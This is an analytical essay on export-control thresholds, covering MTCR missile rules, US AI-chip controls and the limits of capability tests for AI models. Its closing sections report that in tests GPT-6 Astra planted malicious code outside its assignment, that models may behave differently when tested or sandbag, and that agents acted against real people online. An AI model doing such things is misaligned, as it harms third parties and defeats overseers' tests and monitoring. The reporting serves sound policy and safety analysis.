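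Ford maintained that all this was consistent with the Guidelines. He wrote that a presumption of denial does not prohibit exports, and that each government makes its own export decisions. He compared the presumption to the presumption of innocence, which evidence can overcome, and pointed out that every sale would still get an individual review with no presumption of approval.

He is right that the Guidelines allow exceptions, but they limit Category I exports to "rare occasions", and a standing policy for a whole class of aircraft is hard to describe as rare. The comparison with criminal law also weakens his argument, because a court overcomes the presumption of innocence for one defendant at a time, on the evidence in that case. The American policy overcame the presumption of denial for slow drones before anyone had applied to export one.

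### From slow drones to favoured buyers

The next change, President Biden's memorandum of 3 January 2025, was based instead on the buyer. According to a White House fact sheet (2025), agencies were to review exports of certain Category I missiles, drones and space launchers more flexibly if they were going to "certain partners with strong export control systems". The memorandum took effect at once, but Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the government had not released its full text. Outsiders therefore could not tell exactly which buyers or systems qualified.

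In *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy*, Vann Van Diepen, who had led American work on the MTCR for 15 years, compared the memorandum with the policy that had applied since 1993. He concluded that the memorandum apparently ended the traditional American refusal to export any Category I item to a country outside the regime. It also allowed help for some non-members' space launchers, but kept the general policy against supporting their Category I military missiles. Decisions therefore depended again on an item's purpose, which the rule was meant to ignore. The United States had long opposed launcher programmes in Iran and North Korea, arguing that launchers and missiles are interchangeable, and Van Diepen expected that argument to become less persuasive.

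In September 2025 the second Trump administration went further on drones. The State Department announced that it would review drone export requests "similar to how it reviews requests to export manned fighter aircraft" (Kuramitsu 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*). Officials would decide each case under general US arms transfer policy, which takes proliferation into account. The department presented this as building on the 2020 policy, although the quoted sentence does not mention speed.

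The Guidelines exclude manned aircraft, so an official considering an F-16 fighter sale has no MTCR presumption of denial to overcome. If the department really handles an MQ-9 Reaper the same way, the presumption has little effect on the result. But the Reaper is still an unmanned aircraft, and the Annex still puts it in Category I if it can carry 500 kg to 300 km. Reuters (2025) reported that the change would allow the sale of more than 100 Reapers that Saudi Arabia had requested that spring.

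Treating drones like manned aircraft has some logic. An F-16 is much faster than a Reaper and can also carry bombs, so a government willing to sell a country the fighter has trouble explaining why the drone is too dangerous. But the founders left manned aircraft out partly because they saw no feasible way to control an established world market. That exemption was a concession to commerce, and extending it to drones because their market is now large too would weaken the rule wherever trade grows.

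The Commerce Department's 2026 rules kept the original thresholds. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026) made it easier to send long-range cargo and crop-spraying drones to certain allies. Exporters can use a standing licence exception, with notification and reporting duties, instead of applying for the individual licence that exports to most destinations had required. But the exception excludes any drone that meets both Category I thresholds. The bureau expected about 30 fewer licence applications a year.

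A final rule followed on 13 August. The law firm Steptoe explains that the rule lifted national security controls from most civilian drones that fly for less than three hours, but kept missile controls on any drone that can reach 300 km with any payload. The range condition still matters for drones with short flight times, because one that averages a little over 100 km/h can cover 300 km in under three hours. The rule also kept stricter controls on drones with sensitive cameras or navigation equipment, because a buyer could purchase a cheap drone just to remove those parts.

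| Date | American measure | Effect on the MTCR's text | Basis for easier treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Proposed amendment | Would have changed it, but members did not agree | Speed below 800 km/h, later 700 km/h |
| July 2020 | National drone policy | None | Speed below 800 km/h |
| January 2025 | Presidential memorandum | None | The buyer's export controls and partnership with the United States |
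| September 2025 | State Department review policy | None | Comparison with manned fighters |
| January 2026 | Commerce interim rule | None | An allied buyer and a drone below the Category I thresholds; separately, endurance under one hour |
| August 2026 | Commerce final rule | None | Endurance under three hours and range under 300 km; wider use of the January exception |

The 2020 policy and the Commerce rules still contain figures that an exporter can check a product against, while the January 2025 memorandum and the State Department's review policy depend much more on how American officials regard the buyer. Two days after the September announcement, the Congressional Research Service called the new policy's effects on proliferation uncertain, and the Washington Institute, which welcomed the change, saw no clear principles yet for deciding which drones could go to which buyers.

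### Does loosening the rule help or weaken it?

Ford thought the strict rule was bad for non-proliferation as well as for American companies. If members refused to sell large drones, buyers would turn to suppliers outside the regime who scrutinized buyers less and attached fewer conditions. A buyer of an American drone at least has to accept limits on its use and resale. He also argued that any rule based on fixed technical figures becomes outdated as technology advances, and that an institution that cannot adapt may fail. CSIS's *Revising Missile Controls Is Necessary to Help Allies* supported the January 2025 memorandum on related grounds, arguing that stronger allied forces would help prevent more states from acquiring nuclear weapons.

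Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, an American research institute, argued against the policy in 2020, telling Reuters that it "allows others to ignore international restraints". She also doubted that it would win many sales, because the market was moving towards smaller drones, which Category I does not cover. If she was right, the United States was weakening the rule for little commercial gain.

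The objection from precedent applies even if the drones themselves are not dangerous. If the United States can make an exception for slow drones on its own, another member can do the same for a missile it wants to sell. Van Diepen warned in February 2018 that easier rules for drones could help justify easier rules for conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles. Seven years later, the American memorandum covered certain Category I military missiles. This is closer to what he warned of than to Ford's assurance that standards for high-threat systems would not change, though nothing shows that the drone policy caused it.

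There is less evidence about other exporters. The Congressional Research Service cites press and expert reports that China and the United Arab Emirates have sold Category I drones, although an Emirati official told it in December 2018 that his country neither made nor exported them. The 2020 change cannot have started China's sales, because American officials were already citing those sales as a reason for it. This supports Ford's complaint about outside suppliers.

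Some of the competition comes from within the MTCR. An American official told Reuters in 2025 that the new policy would stop the United States from "ceding that space to Turkey and China". Turkey has belonged to the MTCR since 1997, and membership had not kept it out of the market, though its success may owe more to the smaller drones that Stohl described than to any disregard for Category I.

China revised its drone export controls in October 2026, effective 18 November. *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026) reports that the new rules tighten controls on some higher-risk items and simplify exports of others. The American rule of August also uses a three-hour endurance figure, but that alone does not show that one government copied the other. A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry gave national security and non-proliferation as reasons for the revision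 (Xinhua, *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items*, 2026). Because the revision tightened some controls, it is a poor example of the general loosening that critics predicted.

None of these cases shows another exporter using the American policy to justify a sale it would otherwise have refused. The critics' warning is still a prediction, but it remains plausible because a government can follow a precedent without admitting it and many arms negotiations are secret.

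### Interceptors

An interceptor needs a powerful motor to reach an incoming missile in time. An operator may be able to replace a light payload with a heavier one and fire the rocket at the ground. The clearest case is the Arrow, which Israel developed with American money and technology. *U.S.-Israeli Policy for Exporting Arrow Missile Undecided* (Boese, 2002) reported that Van Diepen told senators in July 2002 that the Arrow was a Category I system. The American Patriot is not in Category I, so the test does not cover every missile defence.

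Evidence for the Arrow's offensive potential came from flights as well as calculations. In the Washington Institute's *Arrows for India?* (2003), Richard Speier wrote that testers had also used the Arrow as a target, simulating an offensive missile with a range of several hundred kilometres. Israel wanted to sell the system to India, which had already used the engine of a Soviet air-defence missile, the SA-2, in its Prithvi ballistic missile.

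American officials disagreed about the sale. A Pentagon official told the senators that missile defences were "inherently stabilizing". Van Diepen was more worried about the precedent and warned that similar American exports could make it hard to object if Russia sold Category I rocket technology to Iran. The following March, a White House official, Robert Joseph, wanted to apply the regime without impairing cooperation on missile defence. By then, the review had lasted more than a year without a decision, according to Boese's *Proposed Missile Defense Sale to India Still in Limbo*.

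Li estimated that the naval interceptor the United States was developing with Japan would fall only 39 km short of the 300 km threshold when carrying 500 kg. Allowing for its height at burnout, it would need a burnout speed of about 1.55 km/s instead of 1.42 km/s to reach 300 km, an increase of 9 per cent. If gravity and air resistance reduced its speed by 700 m/s, as they do for the notional missile, an engine with a 6 per cent higher exhaust speed would provide that increase.

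An American official had defended the naval project by saying that "these are defensive systems". Li answered that Category I applies regardless of purpose, which is correct if the missile can reach the threshold. But he went too far in arguing that the United States should refuse the transfer even if it fell in Category II, because nobody could verify how Japan used the knowledge. The Guidelines leave Category II transfers to the exporter's judgment unless the exporter concludes that the buyer wants the technology to deliver weapons of mass destruction.

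Speier suggested selling India missile defence as a service, with Israeli crews deploying Arrow interceptors there and operating them alongside the Indian military. This would protect India but give it little chance to take the rockets apart or fit them with other payloads. He conceded that India wanted the technology and control of the weapons, and would consider such an offer only if it had no alternative. Russia was already discussing the sale of a comparable system.

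## Did export controls on AI chips meet the same problem?

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. As with the MTCR's Category I, the strict treatment applied only to products that reached two thresholds, in this case one for processing and one for data transfer between chips. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, slowed the data transfer in its products without reducing their processing speed and continued selling to China. A year later the government dropped the transfer threshold.

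Nvidia had designed to a published limit, as missile makers do, but its chips really were slower in the respect that the rule measured. The problem was mainly the choice of what to measure, not a false declaration.

### Two thresholds in 2022

AI chips perform very large numbers of multiplications in parallel. Training a large model often takes thousands of them working together, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The chips have to keep exchanging results, so their value for training depends on how fast they communicate as well as how fast they calculate.

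The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips and scored at least 4,800 for processing. The score was the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. A chip could reach 4,800 with 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

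Multiplying a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it used dealt with a trade-off much like a missile's. A chip can usually calculate faster with shorter, less precise numbers, so its speed means little without the number length, just as a missile's range means little without the payload. The bureau told exporters to use the highest score that a chip could achieve in any of its modes, so a maker could not lower the score by quoting a slower mode.

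The transfer condition covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the 600-gigabyte rate, so a chip that software held below that rate still met the condition if it could be reprogrammed to reach it. The MTCR Annex is less explicit about software limits on a missile's range.

The rule relied more on manufacturers' claims. For both figures, it used the highest value that the manufacturer claimed "in a manual or brochure". This is less risky for chips than for missiles, because chip makers normally want to advertise high speeds, while a missile exporter may want to advertise a short range. That incentive changes when a maker designs a chip to stay under a limit. The rule also required exporters to calculate processing at its theoretical maximum. That figure should prevail over a lower one in a brochure, though the text does not specify which applies if they conflict.

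As in Category I, a civilian purpose did not exempt a sale, and most applications faced a presumption of denial. When the Bureau of Industry and Security explained its limits on American help with Chinese chipmaking, it wrote that China's policy of merging civilian and military technology made it harder to tell which goods were for restricted uses. The same reasoning supports a capability test for the chips themselves.

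### The A800 and H800

Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 4,992, and exchanges data at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia introduced the A800 for China, with the same processing speed but a transfer rate of 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 was a similar version of the newer H100, with the transfer rate cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second.

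Nvidia said that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit. If so, the chip complied with the rule's wording as well as its headline figure. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes Nvidia's China-specific chips as legal and says the company designed them around the transfer rate.

A simple calculation shows why the slower links may have mattered so little. Suppose that a group of chips spends 90 seconds of a 100-second training step calculating and 10 seconds exchanging data, and cannot do both at once:

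| Change to the chips | Calculating (s) | Exchanging data (s) | Total (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, 600 gigabytes a second | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Transfer rate cut by a third, to 400 | 90 | 15 | 105 |
| Processing speed cut by a third | 135 | 10 | 145 |
| Transfer rate cut by nine-tenths, to 60 | 90 | 100 | 190 |

The A800's reduction would make this job only 5 per cent longer, and engineers could shrink the loss further by letting the chips calculate while data is in transit. But the same reduction would make a job 25 per cent longer if the chips spent half their time exchanging data.

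The Bureau of Industry and Security's revised rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), concluded that some chips outside the original limits could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Even so, Sastry and colleagues, writing after the revision, list physical limits on networking between chips as a possible way to cap computing power. The last row of the table suggests that a limit on transfer speed would probably have to be much lower than 600 gigabytes a second to slow training severely.

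### The tests adopted in 2023

The revised rule took effect on 17 November 2023. It removed the transfer condition from the main entry for AI chips and replaced the old processing score with two measures:

total processing performance = 2 × multiply-accumulate rate × bit length

performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area

A multiply-accumulate computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula uses the chip's theoretical peak rate for these computations, in trillions per second, summed over all its processing units. The factor of 2 is there because the industry counts each computation as two operations. Bit length is the length of the longest number being multiplied.

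The last definition removed an ambiguity in the 2022 rule, which had used the bit length of the longest input or output. A chip may multiply 16-bit numbers and store the sum in 32 bits, so an exporter might have claimed a length of 16 bits while an official insisted on 32, which would double the score. Commenters also complained that the industry did not define an "operation" consistently. The Bureau of Industry and Security considered writing a guide for exporters but decided to simplify the calculation instead.

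Area is measured in square millimetres and includes only the parts that process data and use non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind found in modern chips. A chipmaker therefore cannot lower the density by adding cheap silicon made with older methods.

The Bureau of Industry and Security added the density test to stop buyers from purchasing more of the smaller chips instead, since many small chips can share the work of a large one. This kind of substitution has no close equivalent in the missile rules, because two missiles that can each carry 250 kg cannot deliver one 500 kg warhead.

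For exports to China, the 2023 rule treated chips as follows:

| Total processing performance | Performance density | Designed or marketed for data centres | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with a presumption of denial | Advance notice |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial | Not covered |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Advance notice | Not covered |
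| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Advance notice | Not covered |
| Any lower combination | – | Not covered | Not covered |

"Advance notice" means that the exporter could use a licence exception after notifying the bureau, which had 25 days to review the sale and could refuse the exception. The exception did not apply to military users or uses. For less powerful chips, then, the rule's restrictions depended on the buyer as well as the hardware, much as the MTCR's do in Category II.

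The control still applied when a covered chip was inside a larger product. One commenter wanted to exempt civilian computers that contained a single such chip, but the Bureau of Industry and Security refused because exporters could use the exemption to get around the rule. The MTCR has a similar rule for Category I items inside other systems.

### One chip under both rules

Take a notional data-centre chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 150 trillion multiply-accumulate computations. It exchanges data at 600 gigabytes a second and has 800 square millimetres of the relevant area. Its total processing performance is 2 × 150 × 16, or 4,800, and its density is 4,800 ÷ 800, or 6.0. The table shows what happens if its maker changes the design and wants to sell the result to China:

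| Version | Transfer rate (gigabytes a second) | Area (mm²) | Total processing performance | Density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 600 | 800 | 4,800 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| Slower links | 400 | 800 | 4,800 | 6.0 | Not covered | Licence |
| Half-size chip | 600 | 400 | 2,400 | 6.0 | Not covered | Licence |
| Quarter-size chip | 600 | 200 | 1,200 | 6.0 | Not covered | Not covered |
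| Half the speed, same area | 600 | 800 | 2,400 | 3.0 | Not covered | Advance notice |
| Slightly slower again | 600 | 800 | 2,384 | 2.98 | Not covered | Not covered |

The old rule did not cover the version with slower links, which resembles the A800, but the new one does. The density test also covers the half-size chip, two of which could replace the original. It does not cover the quarter-size chip, because it applies only once total processing performance reaches 1,600. A buyer could still combine four of these, though connecting more chips costs money, uses power and makes it harder to divide the work efficiently.

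The last version is less than 1 per cent slower than the fifth, but the rule doesn't cover it at all. A chipmaker therefore has the same incentive as the designer of a 290 km missile to stay just below the limit.

### The H20 and memory bandwidth

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, followed this pattern. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance is 2,368, just over 1 per cent below the 2,400 threshold. If its whole area of about 814 square millimetres counts, its density is 2.9, below the 3.2 that would have required notice. Its transfer rate is 900 gigabytes a second, the same as the H100's. The government had stopped limiting that rate, so Nvidia had no regulatory reason to reduce it.

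Neither rule included a threshold for memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads from and writes to its working memory. The 2022 transfer condition had expressly excluded data moving to and from this memory. The H20 has only 15 per cent of the H100's processing speed, but its memory bandwidth is about 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with 3,350 for the main version of the H100.

Memory bandwidth strongly affects how fast a language model can write an answer. The model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and for each one the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers set by training. A model with 70 billion parameters stored in 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 can read all of it at most 57 times a second and an H100 about 48 times, so these are also the most tokens per second each chip can produce for a single user. On this measure, the restricted H100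 is about a sixth slower than the H20, which Nvidia could export.

The H20's advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because it can use each reading of the parameters for all of them, so processing speed matters more. Training also favours the H100, since it requires far more calculation per reading. The H20 was therefore much weaker than the H100 for some work and slightly better for other work. A rule aimed mainly at training would have worked reasonably well against the H20, but the government also worried about how China might use finished models.

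In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip with the same memory bandwidth, transfer rate or combination of the two. Notifying the company directly, without first changing the published thresholds, closed the gap quickly but made the rule less predictable for other makers. The requirement also brought back transfer rate, which the government had removed from the main test 18 months earlier. In July Nvidia said that officials had assured it they would grant licences for the H20.

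### "Designed or marketed" for data centres

The 2023 rule also depended partly on what a chip was for. Below a total processing performance of 4,800, it covered only chips that their makers had designed or marketed for data centres. If two chips both score 4,000 with a density of 6.5, one made for data centres needs a licence, while one designed and marketed only for computer games does not.

The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to keep the thresholds from covering more and more consumer chips as technology improved, since a test based only on performance would eventually restrict ordinary graphics cards. But a buyer can put a consumer chip in a data centre, and how a chip is marketed doesn't change how fast it calculates. The bureau recognized that the boundary was rough and asked the public for technical parameters that would separate consumer chips from data-centre chips more precisely.

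Under this wording, a maker that designed a chip for data centres cannot escape the controls by changing its advertising. Features such as cooling, memory and connectors may show officials what the designers intended. Still, the maker holds most of the evidence about its intentions, as Iran did in the dispute over missiles "designed to be capable" of carrying nuclear weapons. The 4,800 limit reduces the risk, since even a consumer chip above it required advance notice.

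A buyer could also avoid the thresholds by using chips in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited reports that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. It extended the licence requirement to many more countries, with a presumption of approval for most buyers there unless they had a Chinese headquarters or parent company. It also asked companies that rent out computing power whether they should have to check their customers' identities. These measures concern who has access to the chips, which no measure of performance can settle. Washington later tried to control some AI models directly, ordering one developer in June 2026 to obtain licences before giving foreigners access to its two most advanced models, according to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*

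### The H200 and the change of January 2026

The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100 but more memory. Its total processing performance is about 15,800, more than three times the licence threshold, so under the 2023 rule an application to sell it to China faced a presumption of denial. In December 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow such sales.

In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that had a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200, with a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes a second, met both conditions. Exporters still needed a licence and had to arrange independent testing in the United States. The department also capped the volume they could ship to China relative to their American sales.

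The January 2026 rule left the H200 in the controlled category but made approval easier, as American policy had done for large drones. Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it reached both thresholds, so a maker could avoid the control by keeping it below either one. The 2026 rule eased review only for chips below both of its limits, so slowing the processor was not enough if the memory was still too fast.

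This arrangement is harder to design around, but the limits were much higher, so the government could consider exporting a chip with more than six times the H20's processing speed. The new treatment of memory bandwidth therefore did not make the controls stricter overall.

### How close is the parallel?

Missile and chip controls are most alike in how exporters responded. A missile range of 290 km and a chip's total processing performance of 2,368 both appear to have been chosen to stay under a published threshold. In both fields, exporters complied by selling something weaker than the maker's best product, and officials then asked whether the difference was large enough to matter.

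Removing payload from a missile gives it more range, but slowing the A800's links did not make its processors faster. The chip also had no hidden setting in which it met both of the 2022 rule's conditions. Nvidia had reduced the chip's actual performance, much as fitting smaller fuel tanks reduces a missile's range, rather than understating it in the published specifications.

For the same reason, the wording that the United States and China agreed on for missiles in 1994 would not have solved the problem. A ban on chips "inherently capable" of transferring 600 gigabytes a second would still have allowed the A800 if the chip's speed limit was as firm as Nvidia said. The wording helps when a seller understates what the hardware can do, but not when the government has measured a property that matters less than it thought.

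Smaller tanks reduce a missile's range, which the MTCR is meant to limit. The A800's slower links reduced its usefulness for training much less than they reduced the figure in the rule. A better test might have measured how quickly a large group of chips could train a model, but that would depend on the model, the software, the network and the number of chips, so exporters could not calculate it from one chip's specifications. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose a simpler formula, and Nvidia could then design the H20 to stay within its limits. The MTCR has no fixed method for calculating range, so it gives designers a less exact target.

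The United States could also correct its rule much faster, because it had imposed the chip controls on its own. It received 43 relevant sets of comments and published new definitions about a year after the original rule. The MTCR's members, who need consensus, took more than 15 years to define range and payload. The Bureau of Industry and Security still had to weigh acting quickly against giving industry notice. It said delaying the 2022 rule by six months would have allowed Chinese buyers to stockpile parts for supercomputers. The 2023 change to the threshold could not recover the A800s and H800s that Nvidia had already delivered.

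## Can a limit on AI models be set by inherent capability?

A limit on AI models can be based only partly on inherent capability. Testers can show that a model can do something dangerous, and a government could restrict every model that passes such a test. But nobody can calculate the most a model can do, the way an analyst can calculate how far a missile will carry 500 kg. A model that fails a test today may pass it next month with better software around it, even without retraining. The main laws therefore start from the amount of computing used in training, which is easier to check but only loosely related to danger.

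### Training, capability and release

Rules can apply to an AI model at three points. A rule on training compute is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. A capability rule concerns what the finished model can do, such as breaking into a well-defended network. A release rule concerns the version customers get, including any filters the company has added. Missile officials seldom need these distinctions, because the missile they assess is usually the one the buyer will receive.

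The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The maker must then notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce serious risks, but may still train and sell it. The maker can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can put a model trained with less compute in the same category on other evidence, including benchmark results. So the legal test is capability, and compute is used as a sign of it.

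California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act defines the models it covers by compute alone, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers of these models must publish information about risks and report serious incidents. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the European threshold but a fifth of the Californian one.

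Both laws count later training as well as the first large run. A recital in the EU Act, which guides how the Act is interpreted, includes fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) and generating artificial training data, if the developer does this before deployment to improve the model. California's definition counts any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification by the developer. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10²⁴ operations on the first run and 2 × 10²⁴ on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, so the company cannot stay below the European threshold by dividing the work into stages.

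Counting training compute works less well when someone else modifies the model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a second company normally becomes responsible as a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A modification that uses far less could still make the model much more dangerous.

### What raises capability after training

Neither law counts the computing a model uses when someone runs it. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested several models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. On average, the models completed more steps as AISI raised their token budgets, up to 100 million tokens. AISI ran some models only five times at the larger budgets, so the exact curves are uncertain, but the results show no ceiling.

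A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore uses about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations to process 100 million tokens, or two millionths of the European threshold. Adding these operations to the training total would barely change it, even though they could affect whether an attack succeeds.

Prompting a model to keep trying also helps a little. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the American developer's report on its latest model, describes a test in which the model tried to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The model reached an average of 11.80 out of 16 milestones in a single uninterrupted attempt, and 12.61 when the test software told it to keep trying each time it stopped early.

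Larger gains can come from the harness, the software that passes information to a model and controls what it keeps between steps. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives an example from a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the record when it grew too long. Without any retraining, these changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and cut its output to about a sixth.

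A model's measured capability also depends on its tools. ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a harness that let it write and run code. Astra built software for specific games, such as a maze solver that it later extended with rules for combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools. This makes it hard for a regulator to decide which tools to include in a test, since a user can always supply better ones.

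A developer can also train a small model on a larger model's answers, a method called distillation. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. A hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, uses 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations and stays below the European threshold. Further training on a billion tokens of the larger model's answers adds only 4.2 × 10²⁰, about one part in 15,000. If the larger model has a trillion parameters, producing those answers takes another 2 × 10²¹, which is also small by comparison. The total leaves out the computing used to train the larger model, although the small one benefits from it. The gain depends on the answers and on the small model, so only a test can measure it.

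### Two scores for one model

ARC Prize published two headline scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September 2026. The model scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with a second one, the "Provider Adapter". Under the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The adapter also kept its hidden reasoning and condensed long records, as OpenAI had done with GPT-5.6 Sol. The two headline figures also came from different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts:

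| Reasoning setting | Score with the standard harness | Score with the Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At the same maximum setting, the harness accounts for a difference of about 36 percentage points. Greater spending cannot explain it, because the run that scored 99.9 per cent cost less (about $18,800) than the run that scored 62.7 per cent (about $26,100). OpenAI had an interest in promoting the more favourable set-up, but the benchmark's own operator found a similar effect.

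The standard harness suits comparisons between companies because every model faces the same conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent, which came from a different harness, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard one. TNW had made the same comparison in its launch coverage. Under the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, still far above Sol's 7.8.

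The higher score is the relevant one for a limit based on inherent capability, just as the MTCR Annex assumes full tanks when it defines a missile's range. By that reasoning, a regulator should not accept 62.7 per cent if a change of settings gives 99.9. But the higher score does not measure the model's maximum ability either, because a test cannot register further ability when scores are already close to 100 per cent.

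The table also shows why one measurement is not enough for a model. A missile's range with a 500 kg payload determines whether it belongs in Category I, but a model's score does not change as predictably with more reasoning. With the standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little, and with the adapter it did better at "high" than at "max". Some of these differences may be chance, but a tester cannot assume that the highest reasoning setting shows the model's full capability.

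### One model sold as two products

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted customers. The two have identical weights, or parameters, but different safeguards. In Fable 5.1, one filter screens the model's internal activity for signs of cyber-related work and passes suspicious exchanges to a separate model, which helps decide whether to block them. When an exchange is blocked, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces.

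With the safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 built working attacks on flaws in a test version of the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 attempts. Anthropic reports no separate cyber scores for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1's filters fired consistently across the cyber capability tests, so the model performed almost the same as Opus 4.8. OpenAI likewise notes that its published cyber results for Astra reflect special access and "not the default production configuration".

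If officials applied the missile rules literally, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 would probably count as the same item, because Fable's filters resemble a software limit on a missile's range.

That reading is too strict for a service a company runs on computers it controls. A missile's buyer owns the hardware and can work on its software in private, but Fable customers send requests over a network and never receive the weights, so they cannot remove the filters. They can try to trick them, which Anthropic judges to be "extremely difficult, though not impossible". So a regulator could reasonably take the filters into account when deciding whether to allow the public service.

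The same filters offer no protection if a thief copies the weights, and staff inside the company may use the model without the filters. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without outside filters. In all three cases, the relevant capability is that of the unfiltered model.

### Why a test gives only a minimum

An analyst can use the rocket equation to estimate a missile's maximum range, but there is no equation for calculating a model's maximum capability from its parameters or training operations. Developers have found that models generally improve with more compute and data, but they cannot use that trend to predict whether a particular model can break into a particular kind of network.

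Testers have to find the most a model can do by elicitation, which means trying prompts, tools, settings and further training. Success proves that the model can do a task under those conditions, but it may fail only because the testers did not find the right method.

AISI's hardest cyber test shows how wrong such expectations can be. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted route for an attacker, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Astra's median run cost $168.

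AISI described the results as showing minimum capabilities. Better software, larger budgets or a human guiding the model could improve them, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). But parts of the test favoured the attacker. The network had no human defenders, AISI had turned off some Windows protections, and a badly configured router gave the models an easier start than intended. The results are therefore a minimum for that network and do not show that GPT-6.2 Astra could do the same to a well-defended company.

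Failures are harder to interpret. If a model fails 12 attempts in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 22 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, another 12 attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one success. This calculation also assumes that nobody changes the harness, the budget or the prompts. UN inspectors in Iraq faced a similar problem with short test flights, but they could also calculate a missile's range from its design data.

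A test may also measure what a model tends to do instead of what it can do. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested it in a simulation with its cyber classifiers, the filters against misuse, switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra planted malicious code in third-party software projects outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

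For a capability limit, one complete attack is enough to show that the model can carry it out. The percentage is more useful for judging how often a model might attack without authorization. GPT-5.5's 0% is ambiguous, because the model may have been unable to complete such an attack or may not have tried. A missile has no tendency to act without authorization, so officials only have to consider what its owner might do with it.

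Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. AISI called this the main limitation of its Astra results. Developers particularly worry about models sandbagging, or deliberately performing below their ability. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored Mythos 5.1, but the model was among the best the company had tested at completing hidden side tasks undetected, which is weak evidence that future sandbagging might be hard to catch.

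Thorough elicitation can itself do harm. In another routine cyber test, AISI ran one challenge 122 times across several models and found that in 10 runs an agent had acted against real people or organizations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 recorded actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber classifiers disabled, took the other two. A government that required tests of unfiltered models would also need to require secure places to run them.

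### Capability, compute or both

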